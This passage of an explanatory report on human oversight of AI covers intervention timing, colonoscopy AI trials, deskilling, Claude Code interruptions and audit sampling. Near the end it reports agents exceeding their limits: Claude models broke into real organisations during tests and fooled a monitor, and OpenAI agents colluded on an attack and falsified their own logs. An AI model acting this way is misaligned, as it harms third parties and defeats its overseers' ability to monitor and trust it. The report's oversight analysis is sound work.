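Any of the four can be missing. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, the command appears on the screen, but nothing appears when it forgets to make a backup. A stop button can halt a program but can't recall an email it has already sent. Gaube and colleagues similarly write that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out.

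### The timing condition

A person can prevent a particular harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm

Suppose an agent starts emailing 6,000 customers, and each email contains another customer's private details. Someone watching needs 30 seconds to notice, 20 to work out what is wrong and 10 to stop the agent.

| Emails per second | Time to send them all | Sent before the agent stops | Share of harm prevented |
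|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 minutes | 60 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 600 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 minute | 6,000 | 0% |

When harm builds up steadily, the share a person can still prevent is 1 − *t*/*T*, where *t* is the time they take to step in and *T* is the time until all the harm is done. This share is *r* in the break-even formula for real-time intervention. A person who takes equally long to stop either agent can therefore prevent most of the harm from the slow agent but little or none from the fast one.

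The time to notice also depends on how closely the person is watching. Someone who glances at the screen every ten minutes takes five minutes on average to notice anything. By the time they stop the slow agent, it has sent about 330 emails.

Some actions leave almost no time to step in. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives the examples of an agent deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database. A command like that can finish before anyone has read it, so protection has to come from a check beforehand, a limit on the agent's access or a backup. An organisation can also slow a fast system down. If a system produces 100 emails a second and a person needs one minute to step in, 6,000 emails will go out first. If the organisation holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, that person can stop them all.

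Most agent actions leave some chance of repair. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. But an AI model made that estimate from limited context, and a few irreversible actions can still do most of the damage.

### Finding polyps during a colonoscopy

In cancer screening, colonoscopy comes closest to real-time intervention. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and, while drawing the camera back out, inspects the lining for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor accepts or dismisses each mark on the spot.

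Papachrysos, Smedsrud and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software*, measured how quickly people and software notice polyps. Five endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, watched short video clips and pressed a key when they saw a polyp. Their median delay was 2.2 seconds, and polyps stayed in view for 11.5 seconds on average. A typical detection therefore left about nine seconds with the polyp still in view, but the slowest 5% of detections took almost 12 seconds or longer.

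The endoscopists also missed about a quarter of the polyps altogether, which was a bigger problem than reacting slowly. Three AI products found 94% of the polyps on average, with a median delay of half a second. Some of the authors worked for the maker of one product, although it found the fewest polyps of the three. Unlike in a real examination, the endoscopists couldn't slow the video down or go back.

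Trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) combined the results of 48 randomised trials covering 38,986 patients. The three AI products with the best-supported results raised the rate by 15% to 26%.

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 20% and cut missed adenomas by 55%. The AI added only 9 seconds per examination. Doctors also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless.

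Individual trials are often less favourable, especially with experienced doctors. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026) randomised 933 people seen by ten examiners, each with more than ten years' experience. The detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (2024), Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues say that several trials under everyday conditions, including their own, have failed to reproduce the earlier gains.

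Hsu, Kuo and colleagues tested AI-assisted colonoscopy at four Taiwanese hospitals that already found many adenomas (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, 2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 675 | 681 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Rate for less experienced doctors | 58.0% | 47.9% |
| Adenomas per examination | 1.41 | 1.20 |
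| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Minutes spent inspecting the bowel | 9.1 | 8.3 |

The overall difference in detection rate fell just short of statistical significance. Most of the extra adenomas were 5 millimetres or smaller, and detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not clearly improve. Doctors removed harmless polyps about equally often in both groups. Finding more small adenomas also created later work, since 10.4% of patients in the AI group were due a follow-up examination within three to five years, compared with 7.2% in the other group.

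### False alerts, and who is alerting whom

False alerts are frequent but take little time. In a trial analysis described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, the software produced 27.3 false alerts per colonoscopy. Only 5.7% of them needed a closer look, which took 4.8 seconds each, or about 7.5 seconds per examination. Even so, more than 80% of gastroenterologists in a 2023 survey about one product were concerned about excessive false alerts.

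Other studies report fewer than one false alert per colonoscopy. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* attributes the inconsistency to different definitions of a false alert, since some researchers ignore alerts shorter than one or two seconds and more than 90% last less than half a second.

More fundamentally, these studies usually rely on the doctor's own judgment to decide which alerts are false. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* describes a false alert as a box around something the endoscopist did not judge to be a polyp, so a real polyp that the doctor wrongly dismisses counts as a false alert. The figures therefore show how quickly doctors dismiss alerts, but not how often they are right to do so.

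In colonoscopy, the AI alerts the human, whereas someone supervising an AI system has to notice the system's own mistakes. The trials show that a trained person can deal with prompts within seconds and keep working, which is encouraging for setups in which software flags an agent's suspicious actions to an operator. They don't show that people notice problems nobody has flagged, such as a polyp the software missed.

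The doctor also has unusually good control because the camera moves only when the doctor moves it, whereas an agent keeps working while its operator is still thinking.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

Doctors rely on their own skill to catch what the software misses, and regular use of AI might weaken that skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after, when the software was on some days and off on others.

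| Period | AI on? | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the last row of the table doesn't fit well with the idea that AI had weakened only the doctors' unaided work. If that were so, and the software helped as much as trials suggest, examinations with AI should have had a detection rate above 28.4%. Their rate was slightly lower, although that difference could be chance.

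Something else may therefore have lowered detection in both groups. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many of the examinations studied as in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

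Budzyń and colleagues suggest another reading of the same figures, in which AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% in the later period only because unaided detection has dropped. If unaided detection also drops in randomised trials where doctors alternate between working with and without AI, those trials overstate its benefit.

Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop the study found. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails, and recommend regular practice with it switched off. Another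 letter, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, suggests that doctors using AI start looking for its marks instead of polyps. In their response, three of the study's authors call the work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for proper trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

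| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse once it was off than at the start. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, and all of them had up to two years of extra practice by then, which could hide a loss of skill.

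The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital planning to drop its software, but it is less reassuring for supervision, because people who supervise an AI system work with it every day. Van de Sande and colleagues propose measuring performance separately with and without AI, which would show a hospital whether its own staff are affected.

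### How people interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, shows how people supervise an agent without instructions on how to do it. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

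Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without any improvement in supervision. A new user who sees every command in advance can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt, so the same objection counts as an interruption only for the second user. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings pushed new users towards approving each step.

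The rates are per turn, so turn length matters too. If experienced users' turns lasted twice as long, their 9% rate would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than the 5% rate.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, people supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users interrupted to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns and new users in under 2%, if the mix of reasons is the same for both groups.

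Results can also improve while people intervene less. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The data therefore show a different habit, but not whether it is better supervision. Testing that would require an experiment like the one with approval prompts, in which researchers plant a harmful action partway through a run and count how many users stop it in time. The timing condition gives some reason to doubt that supervision is better. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away briefly can miss all of it. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen attentively for that long.

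Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. These pauses avoid the timing problem because the agent waits for an answer. However, they help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so they don't catch errors it makes with high confidence.

### What happens after a correction

Even a well-timed intervention can fail if the system handles the correction badly. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying 300 medical cases to AI systems in stages. At each stage, the system had only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. No real patient received the resulting care.

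In cases from a Chinese cardiology department, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent. When that happens, a supervisor has no action to stop and little to notice, so they have to know what should have happened.

The researchers then took 150 cases in which a system had made its first serious error and continued each in different ways from the same point. In one version, the system was told only that its decision was rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, it received a correction explaining the problem, the right action and the reason.

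| | Rejection only | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved and the next decision sound | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated potential harm within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

For every 100 errors, explaining the correction fixed about 49 more than rejection alone, but it also led to new potential harm in about 10 more cases. Explaining is still much better if the old and new harms are similarly serious. However, only 39.6% of the explained corrections ended with the error fixed, a sound decision and no new danger in the next two stages.

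The corrections themselves were rarely at fault. Some of the new problems arose because systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims that the latest evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after an explained correction and 13% after a rejection. If each affected case had one new problem, these claims account for roughly a third of the difference between explained corrections and rejections. A system that accepts a correction may also propose more tests and treatments, and so have more chances to make mistakes.

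These results are quite uncertain. Doctors and other reviewers with clinical backgrounds judged potential harm, not actual injuries, and they often disagreed. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether the harm was at least moderate was only slightly better than chance. Chen and colleagues tested only smaller open models on two of the three sets of cases, so stronger systems may handle corrections better. The experiment also started from errors that someone had already found, and the corrections didn't come from a busy doctor on a ward.

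The stages in the hospital cases were usually at least a day apart, which leaves time to explain a correction. Someone interrupting a coding agent may have only a few seconds, which is enough to press stop but not to explain what went wrong. They can stop the agent first and write the explanation while it waits. Whoever makes the correction should then check at least the next two decisions, and withdraw the correction if new evidence makes it out of date.

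## Auditing after the fact: what it finds and what it misses

Some mistakes get past both the reviewer and the person watching the system, and many AI outputs have neither. Auditors can still find these mistakes, and they can compare thousands of cases, which a person judging a single output can't do. But they can find a high or a low error rate for the same system, depending on how they pick the cases and what they know when they look at them.

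### The steps of an audit

1. Define an error before looking at any cases.
2. Draw a random sample, and a separate sample of the cases most likely to be wrong.
3. Judge each case without seeing the original decision or knowing what happened afterwards.
4. Compare the two judgements, and classify each error by how serious it was and whether a competent reviewer could have caught it.
5. Trace the cause.
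6. Correct the affected cases where that still helps, and fix the cause.

How an auditor defines a detection can change the number of cancers credited to an AI tool more than threefold. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the tool gave 10 of the 18 interval cancers at least an intermediate risk score, but it marked the cancer itself in only 3.

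In the earlier staffing example, 1% of all outputs were wrong, compared with 6% of the tenth that a good risk score ranked riskiest. A random sample of 300 outputs would contain about 3 errors, and a sample of 300 from the riskiest tenth would contain about 18. The risk-based sample gives the auditor more errors to correct, but the auditor can estimate the system's overall error rate only from the random one.

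### Re-reading the mammograms before an interval cancer

England's breast screening programme audits its interval cancers in much this way. Under the NHS guidance *Breast screening*, at least two readers separately review the mammograms that the programme originally cleared, without seeing the images from the diagnosis. Each records anything abnormal and how suspicious it looks, and only then checks the diagnostic images to confirm that the abnormality was in the same place as the cancer. This check prevents a harmless shadow elsewhere in the breast from being counted as a missed cancer.

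The readers then classify the original screen. They call it "satisfactory" if they see no reason for a recall, and "satisfactory with learning points" if the signs were subtle and not every reader would have acted on them. They call it "unsatisfactory" only if the cancer was obvious and all of them would have recalled the woman. About 80% of interval cancers fall in the first group, 13% in the second and 7% in the third. There are roughly three interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, so about one woman in every 5,000 has a cancer that was obvious on the original screen but missed.

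The rule that all readers must agree keeps this number low. If two readers each have a 70% chance of spotting a particular cancer, they both spot it only 49% of the time. The 7% therefore includes clear mistakes but leaves out many cancers that a good reader might have found.

After an "unsatisfactory" result, the service has to record a safety incident and follow the duty of candour, a legal requirement to be open with patients when something has gone wrong. If a woman was recalled and then wrongly cleared after further tests, the person who did those tests can't review the case but learns the outcome.

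### How hindsight inflates the count

Reviewers of interval cancers know that every woman whose scans they review later had cancer. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammographic interval cancer review*, compared nine readers' opinions at the original screen with their opinions at the audit. In 53 of 85 instances, a reader who had cleared a woman at the screen wanted to recall her at the audit. The study included only cancers that reviewers had judged at least faintly visible, so readers probably change their minds less often across all interval cancers.

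Three other studies kept the cancers the same and changed what the reviewers knew. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, disguised old mammograms as new ones and mixed them into radiologists' daily work. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) had six radiologists in Norway do both blinded and informed reviews of mammograms. Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues (2007), in *Interval breast cancers in screening*, gave six radiologists more information in each of three rounds.

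| Study | Interval cancers | Counted as missed when reviewers knew less | Counted as missed when they knew more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | 21 | 14% | 29% |
| *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* | 231 | 20% | 36% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | 20 | 24% | 42% |

Two of the samples are very small (the gap in the first row is three cancers), but all three studies found a difference in the same direction. In the Norwegian study, the threshold mattered more than the blinding. When a cancer counted as missed only if the old mammogram looked "probably malignant" or worse, the share fell to 1.3%, so the number of misses among the same 231 cancers ranged from 3 to 83.

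This makes programmes hard to compare. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) classed 31% of interval cancers in a Swiss programme as potentially missed, but they counted any visible sign. The English figure on that basis is 20%, not 7%, and the remaining gap could come from the review method. A systematic review cited in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) found a range of 4% to 40%.

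Auditors also raise false alarms. In the study by Ciatto and colleagues, radiologists classed 19% of the mammograms from women without cancer as errors, not far below the 24% for interval cancers in the blinded round.

False alarms like these can swamp an audit of a system that is usually right. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, and the auditor catches 80% of those but also objects to 2% of the sound ones. In 10,000 outputs the auditor reports 80 real errors and 198 false ones, an apparent error rate of 2.8%. An organisation can measure the auditor's false alarm rate by mixing in outputs it knows to be sound, and then correct for it:

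(2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 1%

A second auditor can also look at each alleged error before anyone acts on it.

An auditor should therefore judge each case before seeing either the AI's answer or the outcome. Knowing the outcome is useful later, when the auditor wants to learn what an early sign looks like, so the Norwegian study recommends reviewing cases both with and without that knowledge.

### How many cases to check

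If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no errors at all is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An auditor who checks 300 random cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% error rate, a sample of that size has a 4.9% chance of containing no errors. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

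The same rule gives the sample size needed to include a rare fault. If a fault affects one output in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one example, which takes 50 hours at a minute each. If it affects one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 cases and 500 hours. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who catches 80% of errors needs about 3,750 cases instead of 3,000, and after 300 cases in which they find no errors, they can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.25%.

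Samples of 300 cases are poor at measuring changes in the error rate. Three errors in 300 cases suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 2%, an auditor needs about 2,300 cases from before the change and as many from after it.

Random sampling is close to useless for finding very rare events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had a 12% chance of including at least one of the six. Anthropic would have had to sample about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance.

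Anthropic searched the whole set instead, with AI agents doing much of the work, but the set left out some runs. In August 2026, Anthropic found more transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million of these for an AI model to read, and the search found no further cases as serious.

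A small random sample would almost certainly have missed the break-in, but it could have tested the assumption that the excluded runs had no internet access. If 1% of them did have access, checking 300 at random would probably have revealed it.

### Faults that repeat until someone finds them

Suppose a software update makes an AI system get one kind of request wrong, and requests of that kind come in twice a day. If an auditor checks every 90 days, the fault can cause up to 180 errors before the auditor can find it.

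More errors occur before an audit finds one if the audit covers only a sample. Suppose the system produces 1,000 outputs a day and the auditor checks 300 of each quarter's 90,000. That sample has only a 45% chance of including any of the 180 errors. If it includes none, the fault continues for another quarter. On average, about 400 errors occur before an audit finds one.

Spreading the same work over weekly audits reduces the average only to about 310. Each error has a one in 300 chance of selection, so about 300 errors occur on average before the auditor selects one, however often the audits happen. More frequent audits shorten only the wait between that error and the next audit. To find the fault much sooner, the organisation has to check a larger share of outputs or use other signals, such as complaints.

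Sampling is also worth more when one fault causes repeated errors. It is a poor way to correct errors when each one is separate, as the break-even formula assumes. But if each of these repeated errors does $1,000 of harm, finding and fixing the cause saves $2,000 a day. Checking 300 outputs takes five hours, which costs $200 at $40 an hour. Even if only one quarter in a hundred contains such a fault, and the check has a 45% chance of preventing another 90 days of it, the check is worth about $810 on average.

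Reviewing outputs before a decision can provide the same benefit if someone collects the corrections and looks for a common cause. A reviewer who fixes a recurring mistake without telling anyone prevents only the errors they catch.

### 25,104 chest X-rays

Software can also be used to choose which cases to audit. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial AI system on chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals after radiologists had signed the reports. The system compared its own analysis of each X-ray with the findings in the written report, and flagged the X-ray if it seemed to show something important that the report didn't mention.

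| Stage | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Software compared image and report | 25,104 |
| Software flagged a possible miss | 5,289 |
| Outside radiologist judged it a relevant miss | 47 |
| Hospital's own radiologist agreed | 35 |

There were about 151 flags for each confirmed miss. The outside radiologist reviewed them all in under five hours, at about three seconds each, because most were obviously wrong. At $150 an hour, the review cost about $21 per confirmed miss, not counting the software or the hospitals' time on the last 47 cases. If each flag had taken a minute, it would have cost nearly $380 per confirmed miss.

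Of the 35 misses, 25 were lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer, and 13 of those measured at least a centimetre. One nodule turned out to be ovarian cancer that had spread. Finding a nodule like that weeks or months earlier could easily be worth more than $380. Another six misses were small lung collapses, for which an audit is not much use unless it happens within hours or days, as with the next-morning checks of overnight scans. The study used old X-rays, so it couldn't measure whether catching the misses earlier would have helped any patient.

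The calculation may differ for office work. If a reviewer on $40 an hour needs two minutes to dismiss a flag, dismissing 151 flags costs about $200. The audit is then worth doing only if finding an error prevents more than $200 of harm.

The 35 confirmed misses are a minimum. The outside radiologist worked for the company that makes the software and had no earlier images for comparison. He or she dismissed 99% of the flags, and nobody rechecked the dismissals. The count also leaves out any misses the software didn't flag. Reviewing a random fifth of the X-rays would have covered only about 7 of the 35, but it would have given a rough estimate of how many others there were.

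In this order, the software can't anchor the radiologist, who has already made an independent judgement. In the European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, Topff adds that this order doesn't interrupt the radiologist's reading, and says developers should now reduce the number of flags that people have to review.

### Patterns that no single case shows

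When a system's behaviour drifts as its users or equipment change, the drift shows up only in totals. If a mammography tool recalls too many women, for example, each recall can still look reasonable. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI tool recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its newer one.

A rise in recalls is fairly easy to detect, because nobody has to know which recalls were right, but a fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. In the background test at two London services, only 73 of the 9,266 women had cancers found at screening. If the tool had become ten percentage points worse at finding those cancers, it would have missed about seven more.

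Bias against a small group is difficult to measure for the same reason. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the tool's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first human reader's. At the study's overall cancer rate, that group would have had about 20 cancers, so the gap amounts to about one cancer, which is too few to show bias or rule it out. A general audit is even less likely to detect bias. If a group accounts for 5% of outputs, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of its cases, and finding no errors in those 15 is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. The auditor needs a separate sample from each group that matters.

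With AI agents, the pattern can be in how they act together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

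The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Someone reading one agent's transcript could have seen that agent misbehave, but not how many others were involved or how they divided the work. They could trace assignments from one agent to another. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

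The investigation also shows how much an audit depends on its records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified small parts of their own record so that it showed a different command from the one they ran. Some relevant activity was missing from the data. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. The visits began more than two weeks after the period under study ended.

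### Finding the real cause

Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting accidents and near-misses. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators in such fields use the reports to study single cases and to look for causes across many. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents in the same systematic way and to have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

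The first explanation of an incident can be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins mainly to a configuration mistake. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and their written reasoning suggested they believed it. Anthropic later reran the models from points partway through the incidents, with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the behavior of one model, Claude Mythos 5, until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models pursued their task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

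The two explanations require different fixes. Cutting off internet access would have prevented these break-ins, but it wouldn't change how the model reasons in the next badly configured system. Anthropic also found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. This is a good reason for auditors to judge an agent's actions before reading its explanation.

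### Price's case against relying on the clinician

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an argument by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians. He argues that regulators and hospitals expect doctors to catch the AI's mistakes at the bedside, but most doctors lack the time and training, and automation bias makes them likely to accept a wrong answer.

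Doctors also can't identify some faults while treating individual patients. Price describes pneumonia-detection software that worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings rather than of the disease. A doctor might occasionally notice an odd result, but would need to compare many results with final diagnoses to find the cause.

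In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians limited, clearly defined checking duties and proper training. In the long term, he wants regulators to test whether AI systems work safely with minimal supervision, and experts to monitor them through spot checks and audits of random samples. Toro-Tobon makes a similar complaint in *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, 2026). A doctor who overrules an AI warning of thyroid cancer must justify the decision and may be liable if the AI was right, so responsibility for the software's safety moves from its developer to the doctor.

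But institutional monitoring comes too late for patients already harmed. In the example of the fault that occurs twice a day, about 400 errors get through on average before a quarterly sample finds one. A doctor who caught only a fifth of them would spare about 80 patients. The least experienced radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues did about that well when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If an error is a one-off, with no cause that an audit could fix, only the doctor can help.

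Much therefore depends on how many of a system's errors share a cause and how many of those causes testing can find before release. Price's long-term plan depends on that testing being good, but testing can miss serious problems. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no sign of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins, though those tests had nothing to do with medicine.

A shared national audit can also miss a high error rate at a single hospital. Such an audit is attractive because, as Price notes, many smaller hospitals lack the staff and expertise to test AI systems themselves. But suppose 20 hospitals of equal size use the same software, and it is wrong in 1% of cases at 19 of them and in 10% at the other. A random sample of 300 cases from all 20 would contain four or five errors on average, instead of the three expected if the rate were 1% everywhere, and nobody would notice the difference.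 A sample of 300 from the one hospital would contain about 30.
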